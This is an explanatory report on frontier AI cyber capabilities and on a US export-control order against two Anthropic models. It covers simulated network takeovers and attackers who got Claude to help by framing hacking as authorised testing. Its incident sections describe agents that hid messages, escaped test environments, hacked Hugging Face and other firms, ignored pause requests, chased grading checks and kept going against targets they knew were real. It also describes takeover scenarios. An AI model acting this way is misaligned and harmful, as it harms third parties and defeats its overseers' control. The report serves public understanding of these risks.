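AISI publishes its methods, so its results are far easier to assess than Warner's statement. It uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must get past one security measure to retrieve a hidden text. In a cyber range, the model must combine many such steps across a whole simulated network.

Results on smaller tasks show how fast the ability grew. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, measured tasks by the time a human expert would need. The length of task that models could finish half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was solving nearly three-quarters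 of expert-level tasks and about 93 per cent of tasks one level below, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

These scores measure skills one at a time, but AISI points out that real attacks require dozens of steps across several machines. So it built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit.

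Mythos Preview failed on a second range, which simulated a plant's industrial controls. It got stuck in the office network before reaching the controls, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack them. The Decoder reported in May that a later version of the model got through. That version also completely took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, but with so few attempts, luck could explain the difference.

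Neither range had active defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions noisy enough to set off an alarm. The result showed that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once somebody had given it access, but no competent defence ministry runs its secret systems that way.

AISI built Zero Energy to answer this objection. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zero Energy represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate login systems for its offices, its administrators and its research division. Automated protection runs on the machines, and much of the internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The models were given only their goal, which was to take administrative control of the research division's systems.

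| Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial controls | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Industrial controls | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
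| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Almost any attacker could afford these amounts.

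The models' methods are more worrying than their score. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. A model that only tried known weaknesses would do badly against a well-maintained military network, but one that does original research might find a weakness the network's owners don't know about.

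AISI listed many limits to the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help. There was no security team or AI defender to respond to the automated alerts. One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked fixes released since September. The set-up error was in the router, and it let the models skip the outward-facing computers they were meant to break into first. For defence systems, this last limit matters most, because the error removed much of the stage that separation is supposed to make difficult.

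Other limits matter less for defence than for business. AISI notes that a network housed entirely on the owner's premises is unusual today, since most organisations rely on outside cloud services to check logins. Many classified networks avoid outside services, so in this respect Zero Energy is more like them than like a typical company. Zero Energy also had no old equipment, and such equipment would probably make a real military network easier to take over.

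Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. His assessment seems right. In April the best model sometimes took over a weakly defended network, and by December two models always took over a much stronger one when nobody was there to stop them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, and the institute expects to test other developers' models later.

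### Two real campaigns

Simulations leave out live defenders and unpredictable staff. Two well-documented intrusions had both, although the attackers used models older than Mythos.

In the first case, which Bloomberg reported in February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security said an unknown person had used Anthropic's Claude to attack several Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025. The person asked Claude in Spanish to help find flaws, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data. Claude objected at first and later complied. Gambit estimated that about 150 gigabytes were stolen, including tax and voter records. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute said they had found no sign of a breach. The exact extent remains in dispute, because Gambit sells security products and the agencies had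 reputations to protect.

This is indirect evidence about defence systems, because the targets were civilian agencies that have to deal with the public online, and the case did not involve crossing into a separated network. It does show that one person with a commercial model could do the work of a small team in attacking a government. Stolen tax and identity records could also help a foreign spy service find soldiers or officials with debts and recruit them as insiders, whom an air gap cannot keep out.

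The Chinese campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, bears more directly on defence because Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got Claude to take part by presenting the work as authorised security testing and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

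Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not name the victims or mention any classified or military network. China has denied involvement. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits when people think its models are powerful, but the company also reported Claude's mistakes. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Such mistakes slow the attacker down on a company network, while trying a false password on a closely watched military network could alert the defenders.

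## Whether a model could disrupt large parts of the internet

An attacker who wants to disrupt the internet has no air gap to cross, because web servers and routers are built to accept messages from strangers. The obstacle is that the internet consists of tens of thousands of networks with different owners, equipment and repair practices, so a break-in at one normally leaves the others running. To disrupt a large part of the internet at once, an attacker has to attack something that many of these networks share.

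### How one fault can spread

Computers with different owners share much software besides Linux. Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and several smaller browsers use the same underlying code. Programmers also build on open-source libraries, free components that anyone can reuse, so one library may be part of thousands of products whose users have never heard of it. When a serious flaw in Log4j, a small library that Java programs use to keep logs, became public in December 2021, many companies first had to find out whether their systems contained it.

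Many online services also rely on the same few suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's rented cloud computing, and Cloudflare, by its own count, handles the traffic of about a fifth of all websites. On 20 October 2025 an accidental fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disabled apps, banks and games in many countries for much of a day. About four weeks later, another accident, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, made ChatGPT, X and many other sites unreachable for several hours.

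Automatic updates can spread a fault even faster. They shorten the patch gap because the owner does not have to do anything, but they deliver a mistake or an attacker's code just as quickly as a repair.

The best-known example is an accident. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed machines often could not receive the correction, so somebody had to go to each one and delete a file by hand. Six days later the company reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were working again.

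Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, a firm that estimates the cost of cloud failures for insurers, put the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. The failure also disrupted hospitals, news outlets and government offices, and showed how far key computing services depend on a few providers, according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

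The machines that crashed were less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers. The crashes caused so much trouble because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, banks and hospitals, which many other people rely on. Most of the internet kept working. Linux and Apple machines did not crash that day, and neither did Windows machines without Falcon.

An attacker would find such a crash harder to cause but could make it much harder to repair. CrowdStrike sent the update through its own system, which an outsider would first have to take over. CrowdStrike also told its customers within hours what had gone wrong, and their data was still there once the machines restarted. An attacker could withhold that help and erase the data. In June 2017 Russian military hackers, working without AI, hid destructive code, later called NotPetya, in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code wiped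 computers at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and a White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion.

### What models have found in shared software

Counts of AI-discovered flaws often combine candidate, confirmed, exploitable and repaired flaws. A candidate flaw is one that the model reports. It is confirmed when a person or a reliable test shows that it is real. It is exploitable if an attacker can do something useful with it, and a working exploit is the best proof of that. It counts as repaired once the maker issues a fix, although each machine remains at risk until the fix is installed.

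Most of the thousands of zero-days that Anthropic announced in April were candidates. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by the company's own researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes how they were found. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each report was real and important.

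Professional contractors checked 198 of the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. If the remaining reports are as accurate, Carlini and colleagues calculated, there are over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The remaining reports may be less accurate, however, because the 198 are not a random sample. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the contractors.

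False alarms are still likely to be few, because the team concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, which standard tools can detect reliably. When the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 such reports about Firefox, every one identified a real flaw.

Far fewer flaws give an attacker control of a program than crash it. In another test, the team ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and a handful of more serious ones, and took full control of ten programs, or fewer than 2 for every 100 crashes. Ten is still a lot, because all ten programs had the latest fixes and Opus 4.6 had not taken over any.

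The model improved more at writing exploits. The team gave both models a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already repaired these flaws, and the test left out other barriers that protect real users. In a separate case, though, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to get past such barriers in a browser.

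| Finding | Confirmed | Exploitable | Repaired when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's total of thousands | 198 reports checked by hand | Shown for a small number | Under 1 per cent |
| 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | Yes | Yes, to crash a machine | Yes |
| Flaw in software that runs virtual machines | Yes | Easy to crash the host; the model failed to take it over | No |
| Mozilla's Firefox 150 | 271 | Unclear from the total | 271 |

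Searching for software flaws has become cheap. The thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues think repeated crashes could have brought down company networks or core internet services. But OpenBSD, though popular for firewalls, is far less common than Linux.

The flaw in virtual-machine software may matter more for the internet. Cloud provides use this software to let many customers share one physical computer while preventing them from interfering with each other. A malicious customer who could crash that computer would cut off the others, and one who could take it over might read their data. The team did not name the product because its maker had not yet fixed the flaw.

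Mozilla's figures are the best evidence that models can help with repair. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla had its own engineers to fix the vulnerabilities and can send updates straight to its users. Many volunteers who maintain small libraries have neither advantage, and their fixes reach users only when each product that contains the library is updated.

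A flaw in a shared component can remain exploitable in power plants and water systems long after it has been fixed in browsers and cloud services. Dan Hendrycks, an AI scientist who advises xAI, told Goldstein that operators delay updates because new software may not work with the rest of their equipment, and one failure may set off others.

Even a large stock of unrepaired flaws is not enough to attack the whole internet. An attack can spread by itself from machine to machine only if it uses a flaw that is common, that strangers can reach over the network, and that gives them control without help from a user. None of the three examples of repaired flaws that Anthropic publicised in April meets all these conditions. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines, the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and the Linux flaws help someone who already has an account on the machine. A flaw in FreeBSD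 came closest. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that gave a stranger full control through a file-sharing service, but owners seldom open that service to the whole internet.

### AI agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations' systems during security tests, although nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

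OpenAI's case was the most serious. Agents in training were supposed to work separately, but from May they left notes for one another in an internal service that stored software packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also found a way to reach the internet through the service. On 4 July their traffic overloaded it and it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, but by 8 July the agents had got through again.

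The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. The agents searched other companies' systems for the answers. One of these companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. The agents found login credentials that its users had left publicly exposed, and used these with previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

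Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and had left a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets and checked that its published software was clean. OpenAI later added that one group of agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. On 19 July agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only at that point. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

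The incident at Hugging Face could have been much worse, because many other organisations download files from it. A tampered model or package could have spread to them much as CrowdStrike's update did. The agents had no reason to do this, since they were after test answers, and it is unclear whether they could have done it unnoticed. They also coordinated poorly, and some kept up traffic that blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. Many kept attacking for days after they had the answers, trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grading program did not perform.

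OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three organisations. Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

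In the first incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The models relied on basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Even so, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

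The remaining incident most resembled how a fault spreads through shared software. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download components. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The number stayed small partly because the package was new and no popular program depended on it. To reach millions of machines, the model would have had to tamper with a package they already used.

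Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed the case to the same problem in its test environment, and that OpenAI had disclosed a second, simpler incident with Irregular on 4 August. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* cites a report in The Information that Meta's model altered the other company's internal environment. Meta did not name the company or describe the damage.

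Google, one of the last big developers without such a disclosure, made one in September (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during another test by Irregular. Gemini guessed a password at one company and used credentials from public code repositories at the other two (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). Google said that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real, and did no harm.

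Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own mistakes, and Hugging Face is the only victim to have given a detailed account. These accounts describe stolen data and credentials, an altered system and a good deal of repair work, and the only outage they mention was inside OpenAI. But the incidents show that models could get into ordinary companies' systems without a person choosing the target, and that some victims did not notice.

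### Amodei's forecast and the replies

In September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six to 12 months. That would be between March and September 2027, so it is too early to check. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and warned that a botnet, a network of AI agents linked by malicious software, could cause billions of dollars in damage. He expected the scale to grow if models became more powerful without safeguards.

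The two parts of Amodei's warning differ enormously in scale. A botnet that does billions of dollars of damage, as the CrowdStrike accident did, is fairly easy to imagine on present evidence. A takeover of the internet requires much more, and the CrowdStrike accident came nowhere near one. Amodei has reasons to emphasise a takeover, since he was arguing for a slowdown and his main example was a rival's failure.

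Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed the test set-up. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ETV Bharat, that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was "extremely lax". He said they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, called the Hugging Face attack negligence and rejected the idea that a super-capable AI had gone rogue. He sits on an OpenAI advisory council, but his assessment is unfavourable to the company.

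They are right about the tests with Irregular, where the way to the internet was open. Their explanation covers only part of OpenAI's case. OpenAI concedes that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that the people who handled the July outage did not grasp what this meant. It also traces the secret messages to training in which agents were supposed to cooperate, much as Misra suggested. However, the agents used several previously unknown flaws and found a new way out after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. Better security would have made this harder, but agents capable of it could still do harm.

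Blaming negligence is also less reassuring about the internet than about OpenAI, because many companies, schools and hospitals have weaker security than an AI laboratory. If agents escaped because the laboratory was careless, they or a criminal's agents can get into other careless organisations for the same reason. Misra and Guerrero-Saade respond to the claim that AI developed aims of its own, but an attack on the internet does not require AI to have its own aims, because a person can supply them.

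John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that a model attempting a takeover could not keep reappearing on new machines as its owners shut it down, because the strongest models need huge data centres to run and few places in the world could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, imagined that an agent could get round this by renting computing from a cloud provider, paying with stolen or earned money, and running where its developer could not switch it off.

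The incidents give some support to each view. After the attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse what had happened, so a capable model does not always need a giant data centre. But a swarm needs many copies, and running them costs money and attracts attention. Aguirre's agent would also have to pay for what it used. Anthropic reports that during the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email service instead.

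So far, the agents in the best-documented cases have depended on computers that somebody else could switch off. In May Google described PromptSpy, malicious software that navigates Android phones by sending the screen's contents to Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). Google can refuse those requests. OpenAI could stop its agents' runs and isolate the weights of the model behind the attack. A developer cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model on a criminal's own server, and OpenAI expects that open models will soon match the abilities of its July agents.

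### Four kinds of disruption

Phrases such as "crippling swaths of the internet" could describe anything from a difficult month for security firms to the loss of the whole network, and the evidence is strongest for the least severe of these outcomes.

**Many separate break-ins** are already happening. Axios reported in May that Google had found a North Korean military group using AI to test thousands of exploits. In October, a single criminal used AI agents against more than 100 companies. Break-ins on this scale are expensive, and can be dangerous if a hospital is among the victims, but the rest of the internet keeps running.

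An attacker could cause a regional outage by disabling a single telephone company or power utility. In July 2022, a faulty network change at Rogers, a Canadian operator, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day and stopped many emergency calls. Given what models can now do on simulated networks, an attacker with AI could plausibly cause a similar outage at a company with old equipment, though there is no good public evidence that anyone has.

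Accidents at CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare prove that **a wide but short outage** can happen, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can get inside a supplier that many others use. Nobody has publicly shown an attacker using AI to break into such a supplier and cause a wide outage through it. The most prominent disruptions of autumn 2026, the PHP shutdowns in October and the November outages, came largely from repair work.

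Such accidental outages are short because a supplier can withdraw a bad update, move traffic elsewhere or restore its systems from backups. An attacker with a large stock of unrepaired flaws could strike again after each recovery, so how quickly a few large suppliers repair flaws matters more than any single flaw.

The evidence does not support the idea that AI agents could keep lasting control of large parts of the internet. They would have to hold machines in thousands of separate networks while the owners disconnected and wiped them, and they would need enough computing power of their own to keep running after a developer cut them off. OpenAI's agents kept up their unauthorised activity for nearly ten weeks, from 12 May to 19 July, with one interruption, but for most of that time nobody at the company understood what was happening. OpenAI began shutting down the runs on the day its alarm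 went off.

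## The export control order of June 2026 and its legal basis

The US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress wrote that law for goods, software and technical know-how transferred to foreign recipients, but Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. No court has decided whether the order was lawful. One customer sued but dropped its case once the government lifted the controls.

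### From release to withdrawal

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the model went on sale (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). After researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, reported their jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

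Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by lawyers who represented the customer that sued. Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

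The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough to comply, because a US address does not show its user's citizenship.

Guessing was risky because the penalties were severe. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2021), a wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the department had treated each of 1,000 foreign users as a separate violation, the civil fines alone could have reached $300 million.

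Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that, and Lutnick undid the order in two stages.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with access for others still under discussion |

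The number of institutions comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed the institutions in an annex and also let foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

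On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the risks they "now presented", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. He presumably meant the risks after Anthropic's changes. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding.

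Anthropic had also committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for making that decision and promised no hearing or appeal.

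The government kept some practical control after the legal restriction was lifted. When Anthropic announced the change, it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, American or foreign, but it was still coordinating with officials over which of them could have it.

### The reasons each side gave

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Sacks publicly gave a different reason. He said the jailbreak had allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, so the government had reluctantly turned to export control as a last resort.

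Sacks's reason does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic supplied that model without the cyber safeguards, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards made no difference to it. Lutnick's reason covers both models, because a customer might pass its access on to someone else. Semafor had reported American concern that some partners with access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, were too closely linked to China. That report is the most specific public evidence of a diversion risk, though it concerns a customer's ties and not a known transfer. The risk of diversion would also explain why Mythos 5, whose users the government could approve by name, came back before the better-protected Fable 5.

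Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that officials had given it only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new frontier releases. But the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier. The two sides therefore disagreed more about the evidence and the procedure than about whether a government should ever stop a model.

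Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the evidence at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is awkward for the government. CAISI may still have had good grounds for concern about Mythos 5 or its users. Without access to the evaluation, outsiders can rely only on Kessler's assurance and Anthropic's summary.

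Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Yet on 26 June OpenAI, responding to a government request rather than an order, limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company.

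### How an export control can reach one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. BIS implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These include a control list, which exporters use to check whether a product needs a licence for a given destination.

None of the entries the government was enforcing on that list covered Claude. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the list through its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

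Commerce can get around such a gap with an is-informed letter. Under the act, it may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, and the department does not have to publish a draft rule, invite comments or make the letter public. Kessler told the House hearing that such letters also do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

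Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The usual letter concerns specific buyers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and often precedes a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick sent the same kind of letter, but his covered every foreign person in the world.

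The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco reads controlled source code, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

The legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. An Indian citizen with a green card could therefore have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to tell which users had green cards.

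### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick based the order on a regulation about military intelligence and a statute about emerging technology, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". It applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea.

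*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The objection has some force, because BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines such a use narrowly, as work like building, running or repairing listed military equipment for an intelligence service. But it defines an end user much more broadly, as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces of the countries the rule covers. The government can answer that it needs to show only a risk of the model reaching an organisation such as Russia's GRU, whatever the GRU would do with it.

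The breadth of the order is harder to defend. The regulation names about ten countries, but Lutnick's letter also covered a hospital in Toronto. Commerce could argue that someone in Moscow might use an account opened in Toronto, so only a worldwide requirement would prevent diversion. But then "specific exports" would mean all exports, and the list of countries would hardly limit anything. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

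A licence would also have been difficult to get, because BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement therefore came close to a ban. Congress has set a goal of about 30 days for ordinary licence decisions, which is longer than the episode lasted.

The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. At first sight it suits the order well, because it lists letters to individual companies as a form of interim control. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

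But the provision covers only technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments, which must include a public comment period. In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and his criteria for lifting it.

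A month later, Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, which did not help the department's case. He may be right about letters under the military-intelligence regulation, but a technology can come under section 4817 only through an interagency process.

In a November 2018 notice, Commerce asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, including AI, and for advice on how to define such technologies. Commerce could argue that the identification began then, but the notice did not settle which technologies to control.

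Each side can cite the act's general aims. Congress wanted export controls to keep items away from people who intend to disrupt critical infrastructure, the harm officials feared from these models. It also wanted controls to be transparent and predictable, and warned that unilateral controls are generally less effective when foreigners can get the same items elsewhere.

### Whether an answer from a model is an export

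If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to draft a lease, her prompt travels to a server in the United States, where the model generates the lease and sends it back. She has used the model and received its output, but the weights have stayed on the server. Whether Commerce had authority over her depends on whether the law defines the export as the transfer of the weights, the transfer of the output, or the use of the model.

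Model weights fit export control law best. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes them as the technology item itself. Emailing them abroad is plainly an export. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would not affect them. It would restrict Anthropic's foreign staff, and might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

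**Outputs**, the answers a model gives, provide a stronger argument for the government. Under the act, technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, because the regulations already cover some equipment and software for such attacks. The foreign user receives these answers, so calling this a "release" doesn't stretch the word's meaning. This is a large part of why he finds the government's authority plausible.

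Most of the models' answers, such as a lease, contain no information needed to produce a controlled item. Lutnick's letter restricted two models and did not mention particular kinds of answers. Mayer Brown points out that the letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. BIS has controlled some hacking tools since 2022, but its rules exempt information that people exchange to report and repair flaws. By Anthropic's account, the reported jailbreak produced something close to that.

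Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all answers, Commerce would have to present it as a precaution, on the grounds that blocking every answer is the only safe course if the safeguards cannot reliably block the dangerous ones. The legality of the order would then depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which is disputed.

Another obstacle to the output theory is that Congress has barred the government from using certain powers against "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news. The customer that sued argued that a model's answers belong in this category. The Export Control Reform Act adopts the same limit twice, once for its powers in general and once for emerging technology. The argument is therefore stronger than the Harvard Law Review essay suggests, since the essay treats the limit as part of sanctions law and absent from the export rules.

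In practice, the order stopped remote access, which is where the government's case is weakest. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released to a foreigner who inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or who receives either in a spoken or written exchange. The Harvard essay argues that Fable 5 customers receive no such release because they never see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

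BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Similarly, a person who checks her balance on a bank's website uses the bank's software without receiving it.

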